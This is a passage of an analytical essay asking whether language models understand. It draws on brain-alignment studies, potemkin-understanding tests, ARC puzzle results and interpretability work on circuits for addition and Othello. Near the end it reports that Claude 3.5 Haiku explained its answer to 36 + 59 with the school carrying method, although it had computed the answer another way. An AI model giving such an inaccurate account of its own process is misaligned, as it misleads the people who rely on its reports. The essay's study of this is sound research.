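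The match does not depend on the vocabulary of one language. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) used separate models, each trained only on English, Chinese or French, and recordings of people listening to the same story in those languages. Encoding models fitted to listeners in one language could predict the brain activity of listeners in another. The models and brains must therefore share something about the content of the story. But roughly tracking which topics come up when might be enough to produce this result, so it does not show that the models follow the plot.

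*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also found a match in Mandarin, English and French, but more sceptically suggests that brain scores mainly reflect stable correspondences between word meanings. Each model predicted much the same brain areas well whichever of its layers the researchers used. Two popular explanations, that brains and models both predict upcoming words and that both compress information, did not explain which layers scored best. These results seem to conflict with the finding that the order of GPT-2 XL's layers follows the timing of brain responses, but both could be true because that finding came from electrodes, which time brain activity far more precisely than fMRI does.

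A more ambitious explanation is that models and brains resemble each other because both represent the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "A dog is running" can both come from the same event, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences might end up with similar representations of dogs. Huh and colleagues expect larger models and more varied training to make networks' representations more similar. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea by treating brain activity as a third product of the same reality, so better models should also match brains better.

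If this is right, a match with the brain would suggest that the network's representations mirror the world, which would be evidence of understanding on a model-based account. But the brain would no longer have a special role in the argument. To check whether a network represents the distances between cities correctly, we can compare it with a map, which is more accurate than a scan of a person thinking about those cities. Similarity to the brain would be useful mainly for subjects where we have nothing more accurate to compare the network with.

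The evidence for convergence is mixed. As models improve, brain scores level off in language, and in vision the most accurate networks predict neurons' responses less well than some weaker ones. How similar the networks are to one another also depends on how strictly one compares them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that vision and language models increasingly agree on relations between things, such as whether a dog is more like a wolf than like a chair, but agree much less on exact distances.

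*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that their representations are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. The similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. The paper compares this to mammal brains, whose early visual areas are much alike across species but whose systems for planning and movement differ greatly. Two models can evidently represent a problem in similar ways and still differ in how they solve it.

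Its explanation of the similarity is less convincing. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, not to a common model of reality, because untrained models were more alike (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). But untrained networks may resemble one another in trivial ways, such as all reflecting the length of the input. Training could lower the score while replacing that similarity with a more meaningful one.

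### What follows from a mismatch

Guest and Martin made the defensible claim that a model that does what people do should correlate with human data. If a model does not correlate, then it does not do what people do, provided the recordings and analysis are good enough to detect a match. Logically, then, a mismatch is stronger evidence against human-like processing than a match is for it.

A mismatch with the brain shows that a model does not understand only if human processing is the only way to understand. That premise defines understanding by a human standard, and brain recordings can't support it because they only show what human processing is like. Putnam's and Block's arguments that similar minds could have different materials or methods are reasons to doubt it.

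If two people can understand the same passage with somewhat different patterns of brain activity, an unusual pattern in a machine cannot by itself rule out understanding. Casto and colleagues suggest that a reader's ability to form mental images may affect which brain regions a description engages. A chess player with global aphasia still understands chess despite having lost most of the function of the areas that LLMs match best.

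Suppose two people each start with a 0.5 probability that a model understands. The first thinks the model has a 0.9 chance of matching the brain if it understands and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. A mismatch lowers this person's probability of understanding to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11. The second thinks there are many ways to understand and puts the two chances at 0.6 and 0.5, so the same mismatch lowers the probability only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.25) ≈ 0.44. They can agree about every recording and still disagree about what it implies, because they began with different views on whether understanding has to work as it does in people.

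### Predicting the brain and explaining it

The argument from similarity also assumes that we can identify which brain processes produce understanding. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated a related question in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. According to The Transmitter, several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in networks trained directly on large amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026.

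The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* notes that neural foundation models can learn from the neural activity of different animals and then predict new activity. This suggests that brains share regularities, much as different authors share an alphabet and a grammar. But knowing that these regularities exist doesn't tell us what they do. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick said, "You can't explain one black box with another black box."

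Pavlick's objection also applies to the argument about understanding. If we know neither how the brain produces understanding nor how the network produces its answers, we cannot tell from a correlation between the two whether they share the part that matters for understanding. The network is easier to investigate, however, because researchers can read and change the activity of every unit. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how neuroscience has shifted its focus from causes towards prediction, while machine learning has shifted the other way.

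Brunton and Mineault also debated whether explaining the brain requires modelling the body. Even if it does, a machine might not need a body to understand. A full explanation of how someone adds might mention that they learned to count on their fingers, but someone who never did can understand addition just as well.

### Using the brain as a source of hypotheses

Guest and Martin recommend stating openly what a model is supposed to share with the brain and then comparing rival explanations of the data. A match is a good reason to propose a hypothesis about what the two share. The work on the right temporo-parietal junction, for example, suggests that an LLM might also have components that specialise in what characters believe.

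Neuroscientists already have a suitable control for testing this. The region responds when a story requires readers to infer someone's beliefs, but not when a logically similar story requires them to reason about a physical representation, such as an out-of-date photograph. Researchers could give an LLM both kinds of story, matched for length and vocabulary, and look for components whose activity follows the same pattern. They could then disable any they found. If the model began to fail questions about beliefs but still answered the ones about photographs correctly, the similarity would have predicted something about how the model works that a brain score alone could not.

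A model might instead answer both kinds of question well without any such components. This would show that it does not separate the two tasks as people do, and would give researchers a reason to look for stories on which its method fails. If they found none after a thorough search, the difference from the brain would be a poor reason to deny that the model understands what the characters believe.

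## What patterns of error show

Wrong answers often reveal a method. A pupil who works out 41 − 17 as 36 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and a teacher who notices this can predict that the pupil will answer 26 for 52 − 38. People misunderstand most things in a limited number of ways, so a short test can show whether they have understood, provided its questions catch the usual mistakes. If machines make different mistakes, the same test may miss them. This is a strong reason to consider human cognition when designing tests, even if human-like processing is not part of what understanding is.

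### A test built on human mistakes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a formal argument. They start with a concept, such as the haiku, and the set *X* of all pieces of text relevant to it, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

which assigns 1 to each text that counts as a valid use of the concept on that interpretation, and 0 to each text that does not. Exactly one interpretation, *c*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, right or wrong.

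A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts such that anyone who judges all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. In symbols, if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people's only mistake is thinking the pattern is 5-8-5. The table shows how three interpretations would treat three texts.

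| Interpretation | A definition that gives 5-7-5 | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A mistaken person's | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An imaginary model's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any person who accepts the definition must have the correct interpretation, so the definition alone is a keystone set. The imaginary model accepts the definition but also accepts the 5-8-5 poem, which no person who accepted the definition would accept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages that were only façades, and they call each text that such a model misjudges a potemkin.

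### Whether the mistakes have to match

Let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that LLMs might have. If it equals *F*ₕ, the set for people, then a keystone set *S* for people is also a valid test for LLMs, because its definition covers both. The test can also work when the two sets differ, as long as every mistaken interpretation in *F*ₗ gives the wrong answer to at least one question in *S*. The claim in the paper's abstract that such tests are valid *only* if LLMs misunderstand concepts as people do therefore does not follow.

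A match between human and machine mistakes is sufficient for a valid test but not necessary, because the questions only need to catch the mistakes that the machine makes. A test could still be valid if LLMs made only some of the mistakes that people make, or if they made mistakes that no person makes but that the test happens to catch. For example, a model might count any poem of 17 words as a haiku and reject the 5-7-5 definition. Nobody misunderstands haikus in this way, yet a question about the definition would expose the error. A tester who knew the machine's mistakes could therefore write a keystone set for it without thinking about people.

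Nobody has a list of those mistakes. Teachers have had generations to learn how pupils go wrong, whereas a new model may go wrong in new ways. Mancoridis and colleagues also include the interpretations of any possible LLM in *F*ₗ, but someone could in principle train an LLM to answer the keystone questions correctly and everything else wrongly. If *F*ₗ includes such a model, only a test that asked every question would be valid. The framework is more useful if *F*ₗ covers only the models that developers actually build.

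The definition of understanding is also very strict, since a single misjudged text makes *f* differ from *c*. A poet who knows the 5-7-5 rule but miscounts the syllables in one line would not, by this definition, understand haikus. The framework needs to allow for slips, which is the purpose of the distinction between performance and competence.

### From definition to use

To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone and tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine concepts from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and eleven psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models had to recognise examples, produce examples that met extra conditions,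 and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The failure rates below cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

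The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers because recognising an example is a yes-or-no question, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest gets (1 − *k*)/2 of the questions wrong. Doubling this gives 1 − *k*, the share of questions it guessed. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models did as badly as if they had known 45% of the answers and guessed the rest.

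In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human understanding could produce this combination. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study had no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would avoid, but selected examples cannot show how often people fail. The post guesses that people would do better than the models. It also halves all three failure rates to undo a doubling that had been applied only to the first.

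The lack of a control group matters most for the psychological biases. In one task, the models judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the one given by at least two of three psychologists, so some of the models' errors may be disagreements about borderline cases.

Another objection is that defining a concept is too weak a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required a model to judge several examples correctly before it passed the initial test, and found only modest improvements on later questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet this standard for only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of concepts.

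They also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, disagreement ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, wrote both right and deliberately wrong answers, and then graded them. On this test, o3-mini scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-worst score on the first test and the best on the second. The two tests can't both be good measures of a single quality called coherent understanding. A model that approves nearly every answer, for example, will do badly on the grading test whether or not it understands the subject.

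The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are poor evidence of how often models from late 2026 fail. Testing whether models can use the concepts they define is still worthwhile, because when a person defines a concept well, we usually expect them to be able to use it.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Correct answers can also be based on mistaken ideas. Researchers have studied this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, a simpler set from 2023, has 480 test items built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

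In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three models to state the rule as well as complete the grid. The models received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour. The researchers judged whether each rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit them. They compared the results with people's answers from the 2023 study. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

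| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

If we leave out the unclassifiable rules, people gave the intended rule for 91% of their correct grids. This is the basis for the usual summary of about 70% for models and 90% for people. If everyone who wrote an unclassifiable rule had missed the concept, people would have relied on unintended rules for 26% of their correct grids, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap is uncertain because we don't know what those rules were.

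One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Claude gave that rule, as people did. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids but would fail on similar grids where the bottom shape was denser.

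Marking down rules about the order of the digits merely because people don't use them would be mechanistic chauvinism. The model receives colours as digits, so patterns among the digits are as much a part of its input as patterns among colours are of ours. The better objection is that these rules don't generalize well. If a tester assigned the digits to colours differently, a rule about objects would still work, but a rule about the order of the digits would often fail. This objection makes generality the standard, rather than resemblance to people. People still influence the test, because someone had to decide that the choice of digits should not matter.

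The models might not have used the rules they stated. In the text condition, the finished grid matched the stated rule in 92% to 98% of the cases the researchers could assess. This is some reassurance, but it does not show how the model produced the grid. The models were also inconsistent. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the items three times, a model's rules fell into the same category on all three runs only a little over half the time.

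The models did much worse with pictures than with digits. The share of grids o3 got right fell to 29.2%, although it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items. It often seemed to find the rule but get the grid's size or an object's position wrong. Grid accuracy therefore overestimated how often the models found the intended concept with text but underestimated it with pictures.

Accuracy on ARC puzzles has since risen substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series that involves exploring unfamiliar environments. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Efficiency is better evidence than the score alone that the model grasped the environments, since blind trial and error would waste many actions. Neither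 figure shows whether the model relied on the concepts that people use.

### Solving one grid and solving ten

A rule that solves one test grid by luck is less likely to solve all ten. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. They tested models whose parameters anyone can download, which are not the strongest available. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

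The model was much more reliable on some puzzles than on others, but it often got some grids right and others wrong within the same puzzle. If it had either found the right rule or failed completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the rest. If its chance of success had been the same for every grid, it would have solved all ten in only 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%. The figures fit neither case. The model may have had a partly correct rule, or the right rule and trouble carrying it out. Even a model that always had the right rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would solve all ten grids in only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the puzzles.

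The errors on different concepts suggest that scores depend partly on how hard the answer is to draw. In the original ConceptARC, o3 scored 80% on counting, where people scored 61%, but only 47% on "clean up", where people scored 89%. Clean-up puzzles require the solver to remove stray marks and reproduce the rest of the grid, whereas the answers to counting puzzles were often tiny grids. In the new counting puzzles, the solver has to draw the count as coloured bars or stripes on top of the original grid, and Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% right. The models are different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a low score for "counting" may partly reflect the difficulty of drawing the answer.

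Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles internally. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a label had more similar representations than two that did not. Chance would give 50%. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73% for puzzles that required the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% for puzzles about the same concept. The representations apparently reflected real common features, though not mainly the ones people had used to organise the test. This evidence is only correlational, since the researchers did not change the representations to see whether the model's answers changed.

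Another way to test whether a model has grasped a rule is to ask it to use the rule in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applies the idea of potemkin understanding to ARC by testing each rule in five ways, one of which is producing the new grid. Even a competent solver can easily fail at least one of the five tests. If it passes each with a probability of 0.9 and its errors are independent, it will pass all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. *PotARCin* therefore compares the results with those from an equal number of questions of a single kind. Only a larger drop across the different kinds would suggest that the model's grasp of the rule is inconsistent.

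### When people and models take different tests

Comparing the errors of people and models can mislead if the two work under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with two disputes, as part of their argument about anthropocentric bias.

One pattern of error involves sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "The keys that the man that the women know holds are rusty." Each verb has to agree with its own subject, so "are" goes with "keys", not "man". Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. Lampinen noted in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had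 been tested on. A few examples are hardly enough to teach a model English grammar, so the original failure probably reflected unfamiliarity with the task.

The dispute over letter strings is harder to settle. Most people say that if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then made up new alphabets. In an alphabet that begins x, l, a, w, s, for example, if *xla* changes to *xlw*, then *law* should change to *las*, because s comes after w. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved such problems about as well as the originals, while GPT models did substantially worse.

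Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems require counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People need to keep track of positions too, but they can easily look back at the alphabet. If poor counting caused the failures, they are not good evidence that LLMs cannot reason by analogy. A tester could check this by asking a model which letter follows w in the new alphabet. If the model answered correctly but still failed the analogy, counting would not explain the failure.

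Counting also can't easily explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They altered problems that used digit patterns and short stories, and in most cases again found that people handled the changes better than GPT models did. Matching the plots of two stories doesn't seem to require counting. So their findings are still evidence that these older models reasoned by analogy less flexibly than people, even if the problems with invented alphabets exaggerated the difference.

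### Lessons from a horse and from infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants have faced these problems for over a century. Clever Hans, a German horse, seemed to do arithmetic and read clocks, tapping out answers with a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans could not answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for slight changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping.

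Hans's errors showed that the horse was not doing arithmetic. Someone doing arithmetic should make more mistakes as the sums get harder, whoever is asking, but Hans's success depended on what the questioner knew. Asking a hundred more ordinary questions would only have added to the apparent evidence that he could calculate. Pfungst learned more by thinking of another way the horse could succeed and removing it.

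Mitchell offers six principles for testing AI systems. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, and use control experiments to test other explanations for a system's success. They should vary the questions, investigate the mechanism behind the answers, and separate competence from performance. They should also analyse errors and publish negative results.

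The principle about competence comes partly from research on infants. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers argued that babies know this from a much younger age, but may forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements. Similarly, a model that states the right rule for a picture puzzle and then draws a grid of the wrong size may know the rule but fail to carry it out.

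The research Mitchell uses as an example of good control experiments spanned 17 years. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top with help. When they added or moved the bouncing, the infants' choices depended on the bouncing rather than the helping. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that details of the new experiments might have hidden the climber's goal from the infants. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. AI researchers rarely pursue a single result for so long, and developers would replace the models many times in that period.

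Testers can also predict some of a model's errors from how developers train it. *Embers of autoregression*, a study Mitchell describes, found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than when it was a likely one, even if the tasks were otherwise equivalent. A tester could anticipate this by knowing that the model learned by predicting text, but not by knowing what mistakes people make in long division or decoding. Studying machines in this way begins to fill in the missing list of machine mistakes.

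### Faulty tests and real work

Some errors attributed to models are faults in the benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of leading models' answers that had been marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Benchmark faults accounted for 63% of the cases, and on two of the benchmarks the main problem was the grading. On every benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected problems within four attempts. Anyone using the original errors to study how the models think would have been studying mostly mistakes in the questions or the grading.

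Other failures are real and quite unlike ours. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes visual tasks such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. In July 2026 the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and programming. The models also tended to succeed on different items. Developers have since released stronger models, but the finding is a reason not to assume that machines all share the same pattern of error, so a test designed around one model's weaknesses may miss another's.

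Even a test with correct answers and fair grading may not predict how a model will perform at work. Mitchell writes that benchmark scores rarely predict what a model can do in the real world. One reason is that the training data may contain the test questions. Even if it contains only similar questions, the model may piece together an answer from them without the general ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure.

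In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mitchell writes that AI systems which beat people on many benchmarks still struggle, in ways people do not, with real-world tasks that need the same abilities. Mitchell suggests this mismatch may arise partly because AI researchers neglect established methods for testing cognition.

A model that does a job badly may still understand it. For example, choosing which finding to put first in a research report requires judgment about what readers need, and a model could understand the data well but choose badly. Test results are an imperfect guide to job performance for people as well as models, and two graduates with equal marks may differ greatly in a job. But employers have long experience of how well exam results predict a person's work. They have much less experience with models,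 and a new model may not follow the pattern of the last one.

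## What the inner workings of networks show

Even a long test leaves some doubt about how a model reached its answers. Researchers can reduce that doubt by examining the network itself. In mechanistic interpretability, they look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Studying a circuit can show how general the model's method is and how closely it resembles a human one.

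### Finding a circuit and testing it

A network's activity is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a single unit usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. To address this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The stand-in has 30 million artificial units called features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers inferred what a feature represents from passages of text that activate it. They then traced which features raise or lower the activity of others as the model answers a particular question.

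In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out by first identifying Texas. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut operating alongside these steps.

The stand-in only approximates Claude, so this was still a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated the California features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". A feature that was merely active whenever Texas came up would be unlikely to have this effect. Most comparisons between networks and brain recordings don't include a test of this kind.

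### Addition on a circle

The best-understood circuit is in a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. The network received each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

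The network turns each number into an angle. If a full circle represents 113, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. They add up to 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. Because a full turn leads back to the same angle, the network gets the remainder without dividing by 113.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

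cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then compares the result with the angle of every possible answer *c*. The cosine of the difference is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. On this circle, however, 14 would score 0.998, which is almost as good as 13. The network solves this problem by using five circles on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. It adds up the scores:

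*S*(*c*) = Σ_*k* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

The table shows the scores for three possible answers to 55 + 71 if all five circles count equally. In the real network, the circles for 42 and 52 count about one and a half times as much as the other three, but 13 still scores highest.

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
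| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 21 scores almost as well as 13 on two of the five circles, but its scores on the other three rule it out. Only 13, the correct answer, scores well on all five.

A formula of this kind accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from those scores, the network's error rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, so the rest had been adding to the error.

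Schools don't teach addition this way, but people use the same idea of going round a circle when they work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The method works for every pair of numbers, including the 70% that the network had never seen. If competence depends on generality, the network is competent at this task despite its unusual method. But it can do nothing else. It has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and it cannot add modulo 100. Someone who thinks that understanding modular addition includes knowing what a modulus is could accept this account of the circuit and still deny that the network understands modular addition.

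### From memorising to generalising

Before the network learned this method, it memorised the answers during its first 1,400 passes through the training data, getting nearly all the training pairs right but few of the others. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands more passes, then rose quickly to nearly 100%, an effect researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was much more gradual. They removed the five frequencies from the output of versions of the network saved at different points in training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, this increasingly damaged the answers on the training pairs, which showed that the network was coming to rely on the circle method. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers.

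Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that penalises large connection strengths, pushed the network to drop its memorised answers. The circle method needs smaller connection strengths than memorisation does, so the network could reduce the penalty by relying on the method alone. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not make this transition.

Millière and Rathkopf see this as a case in which another process hides a network's competence. It also shows that it can be hard to say when a competence begins. After 8,000 passes, the network had most of the circle method but still got most new pairs wrong. The ideal conditions for this competence would have to include removing the memorised answers. Only a researcher or further training could do that, so it is a much bigger allowance than giving a pupil a quiet room.

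### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A commercial LLM, which has to do thousands of things besides addition, adds by a less tidy method. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path approximates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. A parallel path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

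Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95, but a worse one would produce an answer that was wrong by exactly ten. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also makes an error of ten, but always gets an answer that is too low, whereas a bad estimate could also make the model's answer too high. Testers could therefore look for answers from the model that are ten too high.

Like most people, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the same example and describe another path that works out the last two digits. They compare such steps to carrying.

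When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, but it had computed the answer through the same parallel paths. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned the explanation from training text in which many people describe carrying the one. Training separately produced circuits that add in another way. Claude's explanation therefore shows that it knows a correct method, but isn't evidence of the method it used. A pupil's account is usually more reliable because the pupil learned addition as a series of explicit steps.

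Claude also uses parts of this method outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active when Claude predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to "What is 36 + 59?" would not help with this prediction, so the circuit is more general than a table of complete sums, although these experiments do not show how well it works for much longer numbers.

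### Evidence for three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to support their three grades of understanding, which concern links between descriptions of one thing, links between things, and rules that tie many facts together. The grades are defined without reference to human processing, so a circuit can qualify no matter how much its method differs from a human's.

Their main evidence for conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reaches its highest activity only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model says as well as responding to what it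 reads.

Researchers have used Othello-GPT, a small language model, to study whether networks understand the state of the world. It learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. One move in Othello can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so the list does not directly show who holds each square. The model still named legal moves in games that began with an opening left out of its training data. Li and colleagues found that they could work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Nanda and others later found a simpler code, in which the model records each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When the researchers changed a disc in this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

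Beckmann and Queloz use the network that adds modulo 113 as their example of principled understanding, because it replaced separate facts with a rule that covers them all. They call this understanding "crystallized", since the circuit does not change after training, and distinguish it from the ability to work out a new rule on the spot. They thought LLMs lacked much of that ability, partly because of the models' results on ARC puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 has since weakened that evidence.

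The interventions make each example persuasive, but the examples come from three different systems, two of which do only one task. None shows a single model with all three grades of understanding of one subject, such as medicine.

### Good circuits beside poor ones

A model that has a good circuit may not rely on it alone. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined. When Claude says which sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, one path goes from his name to basketball, while another responds to the word "sport" and makes the names of all sports more likely. Othello-GPT keeps its record of the board, but it also has rules of thumb about which squares tend to be legal late in the game, and it seems to use the record less in the last few moves. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of memorised answers, shallow rules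 and real understanding.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for this mixture across a whole model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how sharply the model's prediction error would rise if its connections changed slightly, averaged over many texts. The average is high for components that matter for many texts and low for those that matter only for one memorised passage. They removed components with low averages from three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and retested it.

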